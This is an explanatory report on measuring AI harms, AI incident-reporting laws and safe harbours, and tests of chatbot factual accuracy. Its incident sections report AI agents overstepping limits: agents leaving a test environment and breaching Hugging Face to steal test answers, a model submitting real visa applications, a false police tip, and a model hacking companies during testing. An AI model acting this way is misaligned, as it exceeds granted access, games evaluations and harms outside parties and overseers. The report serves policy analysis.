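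Next they estimate total harm and total exposure in two successive periods. They prefer a direct count from an authoritative source. If there isn't one, they combine partial sources, and if those don't have enough data, they ask experts for a plausible range. They give no estimate when the range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. The incident databases provide a minimum, since the true harm can't be lower than the recorded harm, assuming the records are accurate and free of duplicates.

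Dividing harm by exposure gives harm per use, and the direction of the two trends determines the category:

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating | Receding |

Comparing two periods cancels out constant errors. The estimated trend is still right if the true harm is always ten times the estimate, but it is wrong if the error shrinks, for example because journalists become more interested in AI incidents.

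The categories describe the direction of a trend but not its size. A trend is "Mitigating" if harm per use falls while use grows, even if the total number of people harmed rises every year. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise reading the category alongside the estimates.

The method couldn't classify three of its five worked cases. One was wrongful arrests by American police after facial-recognition errors. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests in 2024, but nobody keeps a full record of how often state and local police use the technology. The other two were AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms and investment scams using deepfakes. Attackers don't announce their attempts, and many victims never complain. In such cases the method mainly identifies which data are missing.

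### Chatbots and self-harm

The fifth case was about conversations on suicide and self-harm. A language model searching the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that AI systems responded badly in about 2.4 million such conversations that year.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
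| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases among the OECD's entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses as a share of these conversations | 60% | 33% |

The two entries record deaths that became news, while the estimate of 2.4 million counts poor responses, whatever happened to the person afterwards. Dividing one by the other therefore does not give a capture rate. Most of those conversations presumably did not end in a death, and in many the user may have come to no further harm. Still, the comparison shows how little a news-based database can reveal about private conversations.

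Of the 12 entries for 2025, six concern individual people, three describe safety tests, and three are general accounts of the problem. The language model also estimated how many harms each entry represented, for a total of between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of that total came from two of the general accounts. One of them reported OpenAI's figure for how many users show signs of suicidal thinking. Those users might need help, but the figure doesn't measure how many of them received a bad response.

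The estimate of 2.4 million comes from multiplying several figures together. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, and about 18% of its users are American, which gives about 25 million American users. ChatGPT received about three-quarters of the web traffic to the main AI services at the time, so Mengesha and colleagues scaled this up to 34 million American users of all services. The same calculation for December 2025, starting from about 850 million weekly ChatGPT users, gives 243 million American users. They filled in the months between by assuming steady growth.

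OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applied to 34 million people, this gives 51,000 conversations a week. The yearly totals fit these figures. Multiplying an average of roughly 55 million weekly users in 2024 by 0.15% and by 52 weeks gives a little over 4 million conversations, and the same calculation with roughly 160 million weekly users in 2025 gives a little over 12 million.

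The last step uses OpenAI's tests of how its models respond to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Mengesha and colleagues inferred from these tests that about 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as newer models replaced older ones. Sixty per cent of 4 million is 2.4 million. The monthly figures for 2025 add up to about 4 million.

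Estimated harm therefore rose by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per use fell to about 0.55 of its earlier level. (The division is inverted in the paper, as 3/1.7, but the result is correct.) The trend counts as "Mitigating" because the chance of a bad response in any given conversation fell, even though the total number of bad responses rose.

### How far to trust the estimate

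Several of the inputs are doubtful. The 243 million weekly users nearly equal the 249 million American adults who use the internet, so the figure probably counts many people once for each service they use. The 0.15% figure comes from one announcement about one company's users in late 2025, but the calculation applies it to every service in every week from January 2024. That figure also covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, although the question includes anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

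These problems affect the estimates in the millions more than the trend. The harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses, so an error in the number of users largely cancels when harm is divided by exposure. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

Those results also have weaknesses. OpenAI tested difficult conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may be lower. It published no figures for GPT-4o's predecessors, which people used for part of 2024. Models tend to respond worse as conversations get longer, and some of the people who died had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

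The assumption that other companies' systems improved as much as OpenAI's is particularly uncertain, because ChatGPT's share of use was falling. If the others started with the same 60% failure rate and never improved, a rough recalculation gives a little over 5 million bad responses in 2025, or about 43% of the conversations. Harm per use would still have fallen, but by much less. It might also have risen on services popular with teenagers, such as Character.AI, whose companion chatbots tend to agree with users, and the combined figure would not show this.

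Mengesha and colleagues rate their confidence as medium. They ran a simulation in which the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. It gave a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 9.8% to Escalating and 31.6% to no clear answer.

The yearly totals also hide a sharp fall in harm in the second half of 2025. On the paper's assumptions, American users received about 31,000 bad responses a week in January 2024 and roughly 150,000 a week in July 2025. By December 2025 the number had dropped to about 29,000, although there were seven times as many users as in January 2024. Total harm was still higher in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period. Comparing December 2024 with December 2025 would have shown total harm falling by more than half.

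All of this depends on numbers that OpenAI chose to publish. As of May 2026, Google had not published the share of Gemini users who have such conversations, although Gemini was the second most used service.

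## What AI developers must report, and whether immunity would bring out more

The estimate of how often chatbots respond badly to suicidal users depended on figures that OpenAI chose to publish. In Europe and California, the law now requires developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to a public authority within days, whether or not a journalist or user has noticed them.

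These laws cover few events. In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites) broke into other organisations' computers several times, but none of these incidents clearly met the American threshold for a report. Some reformers want to widen the reporting duties, while others want to protect companies that report voluntarily, as aviation protects pilots.

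### Who must report, to whom and how fast

The European Union's AI Act places a reporting duty on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most powerful ones. Under Article 55, they must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of these outcomes:

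- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A code of practice defines "undue delay" in days. The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to show compliance. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, companies have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model involved and the company's response. The company then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report analysing the cause within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

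The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (Freshfields, 2025) describes a separate duty, in Article 73, for providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone much of the regime for high-risk systems, so this duty may have little effect yet.

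Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones, to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the deadline as 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law will allow 72 hours when they take effect at the beginning of 2027.

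| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | In force |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Starts in 2027 |

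### What falls below the thresholds

California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm. One is death or injury because an outsider stole or altered a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Another is death or injury because the developer lost control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind requires no harm, but the model must deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use the identical definition.

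Suppose a model under test gets onto the internet, and an engineer disconnects it before it reaches anyone else's computer. This near miss would not be a serious incident in the EU, because it did no harm. In California it would count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed catastrophic risk had risen. The EU code calls for data on near misses only when they seem connected to a serious incident the company is already reporting.

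The rules are less clear when a company uses an unreleased model internally. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. California doesn't exempt internal models, but an unreleased model that deleted another firm's files would still fall far short of $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but these describe possible harms and can't replace reports of actual incidents.

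None of these rules require anyone to report an ordinary factual error, such as an AI assistant giving the wrong date for a treaty. If the assistant gives the wrong dose of a medicine and the reader dies, the EU rules could apply, since they cover deaths that a system causes indirectly. But the company would first have to learn of the death and connect it to the answer. California's definition would not apply, because the developer did not lose control of the model and the law does not count one death as a catastrophe. If an assistant falsely told one user that a neighbour had a criminal record, the company would probably not have to report it in Europe. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance covers breaches of fundamental rights only when the interference is significant and on a large scale.

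The reporting duties also don't cover AI systems that no large developer controls. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's rules, calls for independent reporting on open models, which anyone can download and run, and on the agents people build with them. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents.

High thresholds have a practical justification, since too many trivial reports can make the serious ones hard to find. Arnold and Llerena reply that the state laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so reporting more events would take companies little work. But a state office that received a report of every near miss from every developer would still need enough staff to sort them.

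A reporting rule's precise wording matters as well as its threshold. Wei and Heim describe American states that required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted. Some companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had detected a serious breach of its systems by an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI said that agents built on two of its own models, one of them unreleased, were responsible. During an internal evaluation of their hacking skills, the agents had left a closed test environment and gone looking for the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

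Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the breach, but the public learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible only when OpenAI said so. A victim with weaker security might have missed the breach, and a less forthcoming developer might not have revealed its role.

California officials said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more tentative view in July. Nobody had died or suffered injury, so only the category for deception could apply, and every part of its definition must hold at once:

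- **Deception of the developer.** The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers. But they may simply have tried everything that might work, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** This part arguably holds. The breach happened during a test, but OpenAI had designed the test to measure skill at a set task, not to provoke an attack on a real company.
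- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** This is the hardest part to establish, since the breach did limited damage and was a long way from mass injury.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company often can't know whether a model deceived it, or what the event implies about future risk, until someone investigates. A report is supposed to start that investigation, but under this definition the company needs the findings before it knows whether it has to report.

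The breach changed some minds. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a stricter bill he had vetoed two years earlier (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

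OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta set out the argument that it did not, because the breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental right and did no serious harm to property. On the other side, the Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for serious breaches, though neither document is binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

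Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later incident, known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had reported the earlier breach, but the AI Office judged the material that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents to be insufficient and formally asked both companies for more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

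### Visa applications from a test

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a much less dramatic failure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test was instructed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

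Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. California's law almost certainly did not require this, since the applications injured nobody and posed no catastrophic risk. The department might never have found out otherwise, because an incomplete online form presumably looks like one that a person gave up on, whereas an intrusion sets off alarms at a company watching for intruders.

Anthropic's disclosure still came about five months after the first applications. Another of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but for most of that time Anthropic did not know about the tip. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by two months, compared with a week or two at most for a promise of immunity.

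Other companies seem to have missed failures too. Matias and Zhang write that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The developers found these incidents by looking for them, without any new protection from liability.

Other delays came after detection. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked. A firm deadline, with permission to send an incomplete first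 report, would address such delays.

### The federal process

No US federal law generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists narrower rules that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident matters to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people about certain leaks of their personal data. If a model behaves alarmingly in a test but no data leaks and investors are unaffected, the company may have no duty to tell anyone.

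The White House began to build a reporting process in October, days after Anthropic's disclosure. Its new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches and other problems. The task force's leaders had already told companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). But they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, on 15 October. They have until mid-February 2027, 120 days from that meeting, to settle how the government should handle AI.

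The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced AI agents. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and CISA, which protects civilian networks. The guidance defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions, without instructions, that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but not those in which an outsider tricked the agent into misbehaving. A "control near miss" is an event that creates an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of a control incident but does not become one.

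Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like a control incident under this definition. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit even more easily, because nobody has to decide whether the agents deceived anyone. The federal definition therefore covers the two gaps in the state laws, near misses and internal testing. It doesn't cover factual errors, such as an assistant stating a wrong date, because they don't involve a loss of control.

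A company can ignore all of this without breaking the law. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that the agreement leading AI companies signed with the White House in September is also nonbinding, but that on 3 December the two sides agreed deadlines for four of its goals. One of these goals, hiring external safety auditors, is due by the end of the month. The federal process is a useful test of how much companies will report when officials can press but not compel them.

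### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They drew on these and the research literature to identify seven choices that designers of a reporting system have to make. ASRS (the aviation system that NASA runs) and SB 53 have little in common on these choices.

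| Choice | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Evidence for policy, and accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Individuals to NASA | Mainly companies to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety, and some security breaches |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazards and near misses | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Mandatory |
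| Reporter's identity | Secret, then deleted | Known to the state |
| What happens afterwards | Alerts and a public database | State review, with anonymised annual summaries from 2027 |

The choices constrain one another. A system meant to ensure accountability can't be anonymous, and one that collects near misses from individuals is hard to make mandatory, because nobody would know who had failed to report.

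Most of the nine industries run several reporting systems at once. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers. Mandatory reports can make up most of the data. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers legally required to report submit 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the American government's database of problems with medicines and medical devices.

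Several reporting systems can also cover one another's gaps. One study of aircraft hitting wildlife estimated that the FAA's systems, which add at least ten smaller sources to the main one, captured 91% of collisions. That rate is much higher than the hospital figures, although a dead bird on a runway is much easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis.

### How far the aviation analogy holds

The Federal Railroad Administration tried to copy ASRS by setting up a confidential system for reporting close calls and asking NASA to run it. By 2022, only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined, and some companies withdrew because they thought it didn't work. The rail system had the same trusted operator as ASRS and a similar promise of confidentiality, so those two features alone can't explain aviation's success.

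Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be keener. The companies compete fiercely and keep technical details secret. Labour unions, which help run the airlines' own programmes, barely exist in the AI industry. Harm from a general-purpose model may also turn up in a hospital, a bank or a school, so the people who know about it don't share an employer or a regulator.

Pilots and AI companies also face different risks when they report. A pilot who reports a personal mistake risks a fine or a suspended licence, both of which the FAA can waive. An AI company that reports a fault in its product risks lawsuits from people the product harmed, losing customers, and revealing to competitors how its systems work. A regulator can waive its own fines, but it can't bring back customers, and blocking lawsuits would normally take legislation.

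The argument that the authorities would learn nothing without immunity is also weaker for a company than for a pilot. An AI company has logs, and several of its engineers probably know what happened, so an investigator with legal powers could obtain the logs and interview the engineers.

Aviation's rules would not have protected OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, because ASRS gives no immunity for accidents, and an intrusion that harms an outsider resembles an accident more than a near miss. The visa applications are closer to what ASRS was built for. The FAA also requires a five-year wait between waivers. The press reported at least three incidents involving OpenAI's agents between July and September 2026 (Hugging Face, the Australian portal and RubyGems), so under the same rule the company could have lost its protection after the first.

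### The case for a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a promise that information someone volunteers in good faith will not expose them to legal penalties. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends requiring companies to report near misses and incidents in training, testing and internal use, preserve specified data, and accept independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.

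Writing a candid report puts a company at legal risk. Hoefer notes that a good report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers already knew and which safeguards fell short. Someone suing the company would want the same facts. Lawyers who expect a lawsuit will advise engineers to write less, and other developers may then learn nothing from the report, even if it meets the legal requirements.

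Events in 2026 also gave companies reasons to keep quiet. OpenAI reported to the AI Office and received a demand for more information. Anthropic told the government about its visa applications and drew a public warning. Both responses may have been justified, since the authorities needed to know more and there had been delays. But Arnold and Llerena observe that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

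Fear of punishment can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever a risk assessment finds, but there is no rule on how thorough the assessment must be, it can avoid reporting by looking less carefully. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum standards for assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that they aren't punished for finding a problem.

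The federal government has begun to offer a safe harbour for cybersecurity. In November the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that report cyber incidents voluntarily and in good faith (Newsroom America, *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push*, 2026). A memo dated 7 December directs agencies to propose ways to ease the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, 2026). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. The memo concerns threats that companies face, so it would more clearly help a victim such as Hugging Face than the developer whose agents did the damage.

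### The case against

A safe harbour that blocks lawsuits takes away victims' right to sue without their consent. When the FAA waives a pilot's fine, it gives up its own claim. But if a law prevented Hugging Face from suing OpenAI over an incident because OpenAI had reported it to the government, Hugging Face would have to bear its losses so that the industry could learn from the report.

Companies might also use reports as insurance, like the airline that gave its pilots blank ASRS forms. An AI company has far more legal help than a pilot and could report every anomaly in a few vague lines. The company would be protected, but the reader would learn very little.

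Companies may also have little liability for immunity to remove. Fischer and Presta argue that companies mostly bear no legal responsibility when their agents break into other systems, because the main American hacking law requires proof that someone intended the access. If that is right, companies that stay silent are presumably more worried about their reputation, customers and competitors, and no government can grant immunity from those. But courts have not settled the question, and fear of a lawsuit can keep a company quiet even if the lawsuit would fail.

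A narrow safe harbour would prevent anyone from using the report itself as evidence but leave them free to prove the same facts from logs and witnesses. If a report admitted that engineers had seen the same model escape twice before and had carried on, a victim could not quote the admission but could still demand the logs that show the two escapes. A broad safe harbour would excuse the company from any penalty for the event, so in this case it would pay nothing. The narrow version removes much of the reason to write vague reports and limits the victim's case less than the broad version does. Companies would object that an opponent could use the report to work out which logs to ask for, unless the authority keeps it confidential.

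### Protecting employees and obliging companies

A third approach would require companies to report incidents and penalize those that don't, while protecting engineers who made the mistake or raised the alarm from punishment. This fits the aviation analogy better, because an engineer who made a mistake, like a pilot, knows first-hand how it happened.

An engineer might forget to close a network connection before a test, letting an AI agent out of the test environment. If she expects to lose her job, she may close the connection the next morning and say nothing, and the company can't report an incident it doesn't know about. She is more likely to tell her manager if the company can't punish honest mistakes. A manager who wanted to hide the incident would then have to consider that the engineer could lawfully report it to the state.

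California adopted part of this design in SB 53, which protects some employees who disclose serious dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments limited this protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer with the open connection might not qualify. She would also have to show that the danger was catastrophic or that the company had broken the law, so these provisions protect people who expose wrongdoing more than people who admit an everyday mistake.

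Formal protection is also hard to rely on. An engineer on a team of six may be easy to identify even if her report is anonymous, and a company can pass someone over for promotion without giving a reason. AI companies would need a substitute for the union's seat on the airlines' review committees, such as an outside panel.

An example with invented numbers compares the approaches. Suppose that developers' models cause 100 control incidents and near misses in a year.

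| Arrangement | Noticed | Share of noticed events reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly voluntary reporting | 60 | 20% | 12 |
| Safe harbour for companies | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Duty to report near misses | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| The same duty, but companies look less carefully | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| The same duty, with required monitoring and protected employees | 90 | 90% | 81 |

In this example, a duty to report works better than a safe harbour unless it discourages companies from looking for incidents, in which case it works slightly worse. The real percentages are unknown, and no AI regulator has yet tried both approaches. But the 2026 incidents suggest that detection deserves at least as much attention as immunity, which makes Kara's proposals on preserving data and tracing agents to their operators as important as the safe harbour.

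### Who should run the system

Wei and Heim find that regulators usually run mandatory reporting systems, while agencies without the power to punish tend to run systems meant for learning from incidents. A regulator may prefer not to hear about incidents that make its own supervision look poor. But an agency that can't punish also can't insist on repairs.

The natural American candidate for a role like NASA's would be the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, as the federal centre for AI standards and testing is now called. It sits in the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (PBS News, 2026, from the Associated Press). Companies may be warier of it than pilots were of NASA because it communicates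 directly with politicians who have publicly threatened them.

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry coalition that Nvidia initiated, announced plans for its own system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), according to Muncaster (2026) in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported that the alliance had more than 120 members by then. The exchange is meant to cover near misses as well as incidents, and to help organisations protect themselves by learning from one another's failures, according to Antipov (2026) in *Linux Foundation представила SAFE*.

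Companies would be uneasy about sharing secrets with an alliance directed by a competitor. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) raised this concern in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The move gives SAFE a more neutral host, but the foundation can't fine a company that stays out, grant immunity from a regulator or stop a lawsuit. SAFE could work well for technical lessons that members want to share anyway, such as a weakness in a widely used tool, but it is less likely to attract the reports that companies would most like to hide.

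Investigation could be separate from both reporting and punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but has no regulatory role, and companies cooperate partly because they gain access to what it learns by taking part. OpenAI let the research organisation METR investigate the Hugging Face breach. Kara says such limited, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open. A permanent board could decide for itself what to examine.

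### Whether the lessons must be public

The airline whose crew narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 warned only its own pilots. The same could happen with AI if companies report faithfully to an office that doesn't pass on the warnings. Kara notes that the EU's rules don't require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, even with the federal government, which is better placed to judge a threat to national security.

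Publishing everything would be reckless because attackers could use security weaknesses that have not been repaired. Wei and Heim distinguish these weaknesses from safety lessons, which others need in order to avoid the same failure. A reasonable rule would be to tell affected organisations at once, publish the general lesson soon afterwards, and hold back technical details until the repair is complete. Security researchers already handle software flaws in roughly this way.

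Removing names works less well for AI than for aviation because only a handful of companies develop frontier models, whereas ASRS can hide one pilot among many thousands. Readers would recognise the company behind an anonymous summary such as "a developer's agents entered a model-sharing platform in July". California plans to publish anonymised and combined information each year, but with few incidents to combine, the state may have to choose between revealing the company and removing details that would help others. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law's purpose as producing evidence for future policy, which is a reason to keep the details.

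Public disclosure also brings in expertise that a government office may lack. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, outside researchers and employees of rival companies asked how secure the test environment had been, what instructions the agents had received, and how long OpenAI had taken to notice. A confidential report to California, with a date and a short summary, would not have prompted these questions, which Arnold and Llerena thought would improve any later investigation.

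## How often AI assistants get facts wrong, and who notices

The laws on AI incidents don't require a company to report a wrong date or an invented source, so most of the evidence on how common such errors are comes from tests in which fact-checkers, journalists and researchers question AI assistants and grade the answers. The error rates they find range from about 1% of individual claims to more than a third of whole answers, depending largely on what they ask and what they count. Even the low figures imply a very large number of errors. There is much less evidence on how often anyone notices them.

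### Three tests from 2026

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading AI models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple, and others concerned contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which seems to describe the same test, names Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

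Staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic balance. Full Fact published the results in October as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The models answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. But some presented an old policy or figure as current, and several gave a rule that applies in one of the UK's four nations as if it applied in all of them. Full Fact's overview doesn't give an overall error rate. Repeating the test daily is useful because a test on a single day can miss an error that comes and goes.

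NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test that the American broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. They chose 15 false stories that China, Iran or Russia had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral ("did this happen?") and the other assumed the story was true ("why did this happen?"). In July, NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with access to the web. NPR entered the same questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, then compared the chatbots' answers and the search results with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

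In an NPR test, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). They didn't challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers (7%), while the search engines failed completely on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%). The remaining 33 or so chatbot answers were neither clear debunks nor complete failures. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and added a caution only in the sixth paragraph.

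The comparison with search engines is a little uneven. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story, so one good link was enough to pass, even though a user might never click it. But one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised the search engines' failure rate on questions about Russian propaganda. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the links below them, though Google's summaries mostly got the stories right and Bing's mostly did not.

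*The New York Times* also commissioned Oumi, an AI start-up, to analyze Google's summaries, called AI Overviews. According to Ortiz's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October and again in February. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

Oumi took its questions from SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark in which every question has one undisputed answer that doesn't change. Google objected that some of the benchmark's target answers are wrong, that an AI model did the grading, and that people don't search for such things. The last objection is the strongest, because OpenAI kept a question only if it had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make something up, so the questions are probably harder than most. But a benchmark of fixed facts leaves out rules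 and figures that change, and these caused trouble in Full Fact's test.

### The 2025 audit of news answers and later tests

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran the largest earlier audit. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news in 14 languages and graded about 3,000 answers. Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue and 20% contained inaccuracies, including outdated information. ChatGPT was still naming Francis as pope months after his death. Sourcing problems were more common, at 31%, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025). The assistants also got 12% of their direct quotations wrong, and sometimes invented them, according to Popular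 Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news*.

Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots over two weeks in February 2026. Each day the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services. Of 12,600 answers, 1,497 (12%) were wrong. The best system, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right. Average accuracy was 79.3% in Hindi and between 88.9% and 91.3% in the other five services. Most errors occurred because the chatbot couldn't find the right article or answered from a different one on a similar topic.

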